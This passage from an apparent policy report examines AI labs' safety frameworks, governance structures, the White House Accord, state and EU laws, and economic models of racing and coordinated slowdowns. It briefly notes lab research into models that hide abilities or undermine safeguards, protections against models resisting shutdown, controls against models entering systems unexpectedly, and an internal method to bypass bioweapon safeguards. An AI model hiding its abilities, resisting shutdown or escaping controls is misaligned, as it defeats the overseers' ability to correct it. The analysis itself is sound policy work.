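| February 2026, 3.0 | No unconditional pause; new public risk reports and safety goals | Looser on restraint, tighter on disclosure | One lab cannot control the whole industry's risk |
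| April 2026, 3.2 | The company's trust can request outside reviews of risk reports and must approve the reviewers | Tighter | None in the list of changes |
| July 2026, 3.4 | Complete risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance; Anthropic must disclose that it has removed material from public versions | Mixed | Some information had become too sensitive to share so widely |

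Two of the looser versions came when the old rules were about to matter. Version 2.2 took effect eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated that security standard. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out that its newest model had reached a threshold for automating AI research. It published version 3.0 two weeks later. The timing doesn't prove Anthropic was avoiding its own rules, since a company learns most about a rule when it has to apply it. But if a lab has never had to give anything up to keep a promise, the promise is weak evidence of how the lab will behave when it does have to.

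In 2024 Anthropic also disclosed that it had finished one set of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It now commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's procedures, but the review doesn't assess whether its models were safe.

Anthropic has met at least one goal that it did not consider binding. It aimed to develop a way to bypass its own chemical and biological weapons safeguards, using an internal method at least as effective as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. It finished in October 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

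In November 2026 Anthropic apparently went further than its policy required. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10 Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for a doubling of the pace of AI progress. It based this on the models it expected to build, and wrote that its newest released model had probably not met the threshold. Its promise to delay while in the lead was unlikely to apply, because OpenAI was so close behind. Anthropic nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models later that month (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy lets Anthropic pause at any time, but future managers could just as freely decide not to.

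### Anthropic's trust after the stock market listing

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. They cannot veto a change to the policy, but they choose some of the directors who vote on it. Anthropic designed the trust in 2023 so that it would eventually choose a majority of the board.

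This gives some protection in a takeover, because a buyer could acquire most of the ordinary shares and still be unable to replace most of the board. But under the rules Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. If those rules still apply after the November 2026 listing, an investor rescuing the company could demand such a change in return for money.

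Anthropic is also a benefit corporation, as xAI once was, and its directors must balance profit against the responsible development of advanced AI. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares less because of this duty.

Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce this balancing duty. In a private company they need at least 2 percent of the shares, but in a listed company $2 million worth is enough. For a company worth $1 trillion, listing would cut the required stake from $20 billion to $2 million. Winning would still be difficult, because courts give directors wide discretion over how to balance the interests. Shareholders can also vote to end the company's public benefit status, normally by a simple majority.

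### OpenAI's framework, foundation and charter

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework names the abilities that require stronger safeguards before the company releases a model. The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to adjust these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its own safeguards more protective.

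OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met those conditions, and a careless release by one rival is enough to start the process. If each of four rivals had an independent 10 percent chance of such a release in a given year, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. The clause becomes more likely to apply as the number of rivals grows.

In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracks and said it would address persuasion through other rules, such as its limits on political campaigning. It also added research into models that hide their abilities or undermine safeguards.

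In its best-known broken pledge, OpenAI promised in July 2023 to give a new team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. The team was to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 after its two leaders resigned. *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

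The pledge was also smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, 20 percent of its 2023 capacity would equal 0.7 percent of its 2026 capacity. No outsider could measure what the team received, so the pledge was unenforceable.

OpenAI's 2018 charter made a more unusual promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger, but left the details to be worked out case by case. It defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

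The AI Futures Project forecasts a 35 to 65 percent chance of automating all white-collar work before 2028, so the trigger for OpenAI's commitment may already be near. But OpenAI decides which projects share its values and how likely they are to succeed, so it could always conclude that a rival did not qualify. Its investors would lose heavily if one did. Of the commitments considered here, only this one is meant for a lab that has fallen behind, which is when OpenAI would have the most reason to avoid it.

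The OpenAI Foundation has much stronger control. Although it held only about 26 percent of the company after the October 2025 restructuring, it can appoint and remove all the company's directors, so a buyer could not get control by acquiring the other 74 percent. The Foundation's safety committee can also stop the release of a model. OpenAI agreed to these terms with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who can take action if it breaks them.

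The arrangement could still fail in practice. When it began, the foundation and the company had almost the same board members. Legal control also gives a board little power if the lab's researchers can take their work to another company. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days.

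### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In the February 2025 revision, it wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In September 2025, it added protections against harmful manipulation and against models that might resist shutdown. Google can revise the framework without anyone else's consent.

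Meta's framework of February 2025 similarly depended on rivals because of how it defined risk. Meta promised to stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack and Meta could not reduce that risk. If a competitor's model already made the same attack possible, this promise would arguably not apply. Meta also promised not to release a model that would significantly help an attacker, so a rival's model would not free Meta from every restriction.

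SpaceX's framework still binds only its subsidiary, xAI LLC, and no longer has numerical limits on releases. Musk has the final say over it, and Zuckerberg over Meta's, because each holds most of his company's votes. Their voting control makes a takeover they oppose almost impossible, but it provides no check on either of them.

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

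Twelve of the 20 had published a framework by early 2025 or soon after, according to a count by METR. No organisation had the power to penalise the others. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without publishing full details of its safety tests. Google said it was meeting them.

A summit can collect safety commitments only from the companies that look important at the time. Of the five labs less than six months behind the best model in December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon had signed the commitments, but Moonshot had not. Other signatories, including Inflection and 01.AI, had left the competition.

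Two groups of researchers have scored companies on such promises. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how well they had carried out the commitments they made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was slightly above 50 percent. The average for protecting models from theft was 17 percent, with 11 companies scoring zero. The scores rely on public evidence, so a company with good security that it never described would also score zero.

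Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the 12 frameworks that companies published after the Seoul AI summit. None scored above 35 percent against 65 criteria taken largely from other high-risk industries. The scores measure the quality of the promises, not whether the companies kept them.

### The White House Accord and its deadlines

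Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but did not sign, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the text (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

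The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House announced dates after meeting the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
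| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Outsiders will be able to check some of this, such as whether a company has announced a plan, but other parts are vague. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies will only "aim" to hold the board meeting. The controls should ensure that models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

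The signatories called the Accord "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*). The government does have informal power over them. Its AI task force told labs in October to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A company that wants government contracts has good reason to cooperate.

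That pressure could disappear with a change of government. In July 2023, AI companies made safety commitments to the Biden administration, which left office 18 months later. A voluntary accord can therefore weaken even if all its signatories survive.

New competitors will also reduce its coverage. The Accord covers three of today's five frontier labs, or 60 percent. In the middle case of the forecast, 2.4 of the five remain at the frontier after five years, out of 3.9 frontier labs in total. If the signatories last no longer than the others and no newcomer signs, the Accord will cover

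(0.6 × 2.4) / 3.9 = 0.37

or 37 percent of frontier labs. A law that applies to every lab above some threshold doesn't have this problem.

### Duties under California, New York and European law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

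The law makes it harder to ignore a framework, but a company can still loosen one. Anthropic also keeps its voluntary policy separate from the documents it writes to comply with laws such as SB 53. California may therefore be able to enforce the compliance documents but not the better-known policy.

A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates include any company that controls the developer or shares a parent with it, so SpaceX's revenue counts towards the threshold for its AI subsidiary. The threshold matters more for a lab in decline. Suppose a lab called Larkfield earns $600 million in 2027 and $400 million in 2028. It must have a framework in 2028 but not in 2029, even if its models are just as dangerous. If a large cloud company then buys Larkfield, the parent's revenue counts and Larkfield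 must have a framework again.

It is less clear how SB 53 would treat the sale of a model on its own. The law defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model using the required computing power. A company that bought Larkfield's finished model and had never trained one itself might not qualify. If it bought Larkfield's shares instead, Larkfield would still be the developer.

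New York's legislature dealt with this gap in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. In that version, a buyer that received all the rights to a model took over the developer's duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amendments replaced a threshold based on computing spending with one of $500 million in revenue. They also rewrote the definitions, so the original transfer rule may no longer apply. From January 2027, large developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

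The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold and larger fines. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, regardless of the provider's revenue. The provider of such a model must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $68 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum would be about $2 billion.

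The provider is whoever puts a model on the European market under its own name, so a new owner that does this takes on the duties. A company that substantially modifies someone else's model can also become a provider. The Commission's guidelines suggest this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. But a lab could avoid some of these duties by staying out of the European market, and a large fine has little effect on a bankrupt lab.

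These laws came partly from the voluntary policies, which GovAI describes as a foundation for all three. Labs now say publicly that they want more legislation. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* calls for "more than voluntary commitments". Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legal requirements for independent evaluators inside labs and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act sets such a speed limit, so a lab's decision to slow down is still voluntary.

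| Commitment | Whom it binds | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | After a change of control | If the lab falls behind or runs short of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Anthropic | Its board, after consulting the trust | No outsider directly | A new board can rewrite it | The promise to delay while in the lead ends |
| Anthropic's trust | Anthropic and its shareholders | A large majority of shareholders (2023 rules) | Trustees, through the courts | Makes a takeover harder | A rescuer could demand changes |
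| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | OpenAI | The foundation's safety committee | Depends on the foundation | Can loosen if a rival lacks safeguards |
| OpenAI Foundation's control | OpenAI | The foundation, under state supervision | Two attorneys general | A buyer needs the foundation's agreement | Continues, but staff can leave |
| OpenAI's charter promise | OpenAI | OpenAI | Nobody outside, in practice | A new board could drop it | Meant to apply when a rival is ahead |
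| Google DeepMind's framework | Google | Google | No outsider directly | A new owner could rewrite it | May depend on what rivals do |
| Meta's framework | Meta | Meta | No outsider directly | Unlikely while Zuckerberg holds most votes | A rival's model can weaken the test for stopping |
| SpaceX's framework | xAI LLC | SpaceX | California, for the framework required by law | Unlikely while Musk holds most votes | No fixed limits to protect |
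| Seoul commitments | 20 signatories | Each company sets its own thresholds | Nobody | A new owner can withdraw | Same promise, but the lab can move its thresholds |
| White House Accord | Six signatories | The companies and the government | Nobody formally | A new owner can withdraw | Same promise, without penalties |
| SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties need $500 million in revenue | California's legislature, or Congress by overriding it | California's attorney general | Stays with the company; unclear if only the model is sold | Most duties end if revenue falls far enough |
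| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers with over $500 million in revenue | New York's legislature, or Congress by overriding it | New York's attorney general | Stays with the company; check the amended text for sales of a model | Most duties end if revenue falls far enough |
| EU AI Act | Providers of models presumed to pose systemic risk, above 10^25 operations | EU lawmakers | European Commission | Applies to whoever markets the model | No revenue threshold, but fines may go unpaid |

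## How the number of competing labs affects safety

Some of today's safety commitments loosen when a rival catches up or takes fewer precautions. For example, Anthropic promises to delay a dangerous model only while it has a significant lead. Consolidation could make such promises easier to keep, because a lab with fewer rivals might hold its lead for longer. In most economic models of AI races, more competitors bring more danger, but these models omit several ways in which having many labs can make people safer.

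### Winning by skipping precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest ability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

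Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and beating a rival is worth *se* to it. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/*n* when there are *n* teams. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

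The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*. With µ and *e* both at 1, the probability is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. Each team in a larger field is less likely to win, so it has less reason to care how safe its own AI would be.

The effect can reverse when each team knows only its own ability. High-ability teams then take few risks, and adding teams makes it more likely that a high-ability team wins. The table applies the paper's formulas to teams with an enmity of 0.5. When µ is 5, ability matters much more than skipping precautions.

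| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own ability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Labs today can test each other's public models but not their internal ones, so they fall between the last two rows. Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to merge, because fewer teams meant less danger in most cases.

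A merger could raise the risk of disaster if it left the remaining teams more hostile to one another. If µ is 1 and no team knows its own ability or its rivals', three teams with an enmity of 0.4 have a 17 percent chance of disaster, while two teams with an enmity of 0.9 have a 44 percent chance. Consolidating into one American and one Chinese lab might therefore be worse than having three labs that trust one another.

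### Labs that share the danger of going fast

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose how careful to be, whereas in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, labs choose how fast to go. Gan's model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power goes to making its models more capable. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them.

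Labs also compete for a commercial prize, and finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning it. A one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. Delay has a benefit too, because safety research has more time to reduce the danger. If V is the amount by which one more month of delay cuts the total hazard (a measure of accumulated risk), a racing lab accepts the delay only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

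Here N is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly the prize depends on speed, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, *r* at 0.25 percent, κ at 7.5 percent and π at one half, the delay has to cut the hazard by 8.3 percentage points before a lab will accept it. If every lab had to use the same research share, set to maximise their joint profits, a cut of only 0.25 points would justify the delay, because the danger to all the labs would be counted and no lab could use speed to take the prize from another.

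| Situation | Computing power spent on research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95%, the maximum | 14.6 months | 81% |

Going from three labs to two cuts the risk by 22 percentage points, while a common rule for all three cuts it by 69 points. Consolidation is therefore a poor substitute for a rule, even in a model in which having fewer labs lowers the risk.

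The table is based on the assumption that adding a lab doesn't add danger if every lab works at the same speed. Gan also tested the case where each new lab adds its own danger. Labs may then do less research as their number rises above three, but the total risk still rose with each lab added, from one to five.

One lab can do little to reduce the risk by itself. If one of the three cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the others slow only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, and this reduction is 27 percent of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs.

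A smaller cut could even lead rivals to speed up. With N labs, rivals slow down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value each lab keeps whether or not it wins. That threshold is 0 for two labs, 3 for three and 8 for four, so when one lab slows down, its rivals are more likely to do the same if there are fewer labs.

Many of these numbers follow from assumptions. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent risk and the three labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed the discount rate, the size of the prize and the 50 percent research share, and chose κ so that three racing labs would settle on that share. Of the 18 and 69 months, only the 69 is therefore a result of the model. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

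No value of κ makes labs choose the 50 percent share if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months or the risk at full speed is below about 11.8 percent. The same is true if a 12-month pause would leave the risk above about 49 percent, or if more than about 79 percent of the danger comes from having powerful models rather than from training stronger ones.

These cases are plausible. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the takeoff period range from 9 to 18 months, and median risk estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent, although those surveys did not cover a race at full speed. The failures don't mean labs would stop racing. With a takeoff period of 9 or 12 months and the original κ, they race at the maximum. At very low risk, they would spend more than half their computing power on research even without a prize.

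### Splitting the same resources among more labs

In Gan's model, each new lab brings its own computers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead divides a fixed pool of resources among the firms. With more firms, more of the pool goes to speed and less to safety. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of success is negative. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

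Giving each firm more resources reduces the risk if the number of firms is below the same critical number, because they can spend more on safety as well as speed, but increases it if there are more firms than that. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting them. The researchers are also more hopeful than Gan about one firm's restraint, since they expect rivals to slow down if its commitment is credible.

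But in an earlier model by one of the three, Polborn (2025), the danger appeared as soon as there were two competitors, and additional ones made the race less reckless. If that is right, merging five labs into two would make the race more reckless, and only a merger into one would remove the danger. In these models, competition creates a danger that one lab alone would not face, but the models differ on whether five labs are worse than two.

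### Could a few labs slow down together?

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would hold back without government intervention. Each firm can develop at any speed from zero to full. Safety research advances at a steady rate *g*, measured as a fraction of full speed. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. If they start level with safety research, they earn at least as much by keeping pace with it as by racing forever when

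λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

where λ is the average hazard from racing, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If safety research moves at 60 percent of full speed, and racing together would raise profits by 10 percent a year, the threshold is 0.4 × 10, or 4 percent a year.

Two firms may race even when both would gain from holding back, because each expects the other to race. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the hazard is low and that racing stops being stable when the hazard is high. At levels in between, firms may either race or hold back. Hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds.

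Armstrong and colleagues found that teams were often safer when they knew less about one another. In their model, teams choose a level of safety once and cannot react to each other. Real labs can speed up when a rival does, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is probably the better guide to whether an agreement would last.

A larger group could also stop in principle. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents another model, in which a firm that stops cannot start again. If everyone sees immediately when a firm stops, no firm goes beyond a certain point, however many firms there are. Each one stops because it knows the others will see this and stop too.

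The argument fails if firms don't trust each other to behave rationally. When two firms each think it likely enough that the other will never stop racing, both race until disaster. More labs make this problem worse. If each rival has a 5 percent chance of being a firm that never stops, a lab with four rivals has a 19 percent chance of facing at least one.

A small group is also easier to monitor. Three labs inspecting one another would need three bilateral agreements, while ten would need 45. A single outside inspector could avoid most of these agreements but would still need access to every lab. Faster monitoring can also discourage labs from stopping first, since a lab that will soon know whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait.

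### What people would lose with fewer labs

Each lab makes a separate attempt to make AI safe. If each had an independent 20 percent chance of finding a reliable way to control very capable models, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 67 percent with five labs and 36 percent with two. The advantage of having more labs is smaller if they all use similar methods, as today's do, or if the successful lab keeps its method secret. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms are also more likely to release AI too early when their technologies are alike. They also find that a firm may wait so that it can learn from its rivals' experience, which a lab without rivals could not do.

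With fewer labs, outsiders would have fewer safety practices to compare. A regulator can doubt a lab's claim that a safety test is impractical if another lab already runs it. Competition for staff can also improve standards. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and writes that those companies then become much more interested in it. This "race to the top" depends on there being several employers. Amodei acknowledges that it works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

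With fewer labs, a single mistake would affect more people. Suppose every lab has an independent 5 percent chance each year of releasing a seriously flawed model. If one lab serves everyone, there is a 5 percent chance that a flaw affects all users. If five labs split the users equally, the chance of at least one flawed model rises to 23 percent, but each such model affects only a fifth of users. The average number of people affected is the same in both cases.

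Whether five labs are safer than one depends on how far the damage spreads. If a bad model gives its own customers wrong medical advice, five labs are safer. If a single uncontrolled model could harm everyone, five labs give five chances for that to happen. The racing models assume that a disaster at one lab affects everybody, which is one reason fewer labs are safer in those models.

The models also leave out political power. If two companies made all the most capable AI, a handful of executives could decide what it would refuse to do and who could use it. A customer or government that objected would have few alternatives. Two companies would find it easier than a larger group to agree on a pause, but also to agree on high prices or lobby together against a safety law.

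### Attempts to slow down in 2026

At the World Economic Forum in January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would probably support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei replied that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh). In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs asked the US government to help develop ways to slow AI if necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Sam Altman said that a security breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training, and that labs might have to pace development to give society time to prepare (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

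Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and argued that labs had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside labs, having democratic governments and industry jointly set the pace, and coordinating with China. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Days later, OpenAI revealed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*.

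If the companies agreed on how fast to develop AI, they might break competition law. Courts can treat an agreement between competitors to produce less as illegal under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. In June, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that the law might prevent even a coordinated, verified pause. Amodei asked the government to mediate or grant waivers. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, did not expect to need a waiver, pointing out that airlines already share safety information.

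The two men may have had different kinds of cooperation in mind. Sharing safety test results is much less risky legally than agreeing to delay the next model. A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would exempt some safety cooperation from antitrust law. A speed limit imposed by law would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because labs would be obeying a rule rather than making a deal with each other. The White House Accord sets no such limit.

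Competition law also discourages consolidation. If two of five equal labs merged, the HHI would rise from 2,000 to 2,800, and US regulators would presume the merger illegal.

Smaller companies suspect that the leaders want protection. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called the proposals "a cartel by another name", and FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both regulation and an antitrust exemption. Critics told NPR that a slowdown could strengthen the leaders just as others were trying to catch up (Allyn, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, 2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objected to letting Amodei set the pace while Anthropic was winning the race. Amodei answered an earlier accusation of this kind by saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that put frontier companies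 at a disadvantage (Fortune, 2026).

Whether a slowdown protects the leaders depends on who has to slow down. If only frontier labs paused for six months, a lab six months behind could catch up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the firm that is behind keeps developing at full speed while the leader waits. If every lab had to slow down equally, the followers would stay behind for longer. Expensive licences or audits for every lab would hurt small companies most.

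Anthropic unilaterally delayed the training of its next model from November to January to give itself time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its trained parameters. Amodei announced the delay of at least six weeks on November 30 and said that no incident had prompted it, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

The AI Futures Project estimates from its model that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because most of Anthropic's work towards later models continues during the delay. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research would have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept to this wait throughout the takeoff period, it would postpone full automation of AI research by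 about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

Anthropic's delay shows that a leading lab will accept some restraint with a rival close behind, but it doesn't show that the lab would accept a delay long enough to lose the lead. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that OpenAI also wants to pace development. A similar delay at OpenAI or Google would be better evidence that restraint can spread.

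### When a new leader has made no promises

The racing models include the number of labs but not their commitments, so they treat any group of five labs the same way. Of the five labs less than six months behind the best model, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the White House Accord, while Moonshot and Amazon have not. If OpenAI bought Anthropic and kept both sets of commitments, this consolidation would leave four labs, two of them signatories. If a start-up with no commitments replaced Anthropic, this turnover would leave five labs, two of them signatories. Both changes would remove one signatory, but only turnover would add a competitor with no commitments.

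Turnover also makes agreements harder to maintain. Labs that have competed for years know something about how the others behave, but a new leader has no track record. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, its rivals would have less reason to believe that it would stop when they did.

Restraint can cause turnover among the leading labs. In Gan's model, a rule common to all labs adds 51 months to the takeoff period, but Amodei says American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the rule bound only American labs, a Chinese lab could take the lead long before the period ended.
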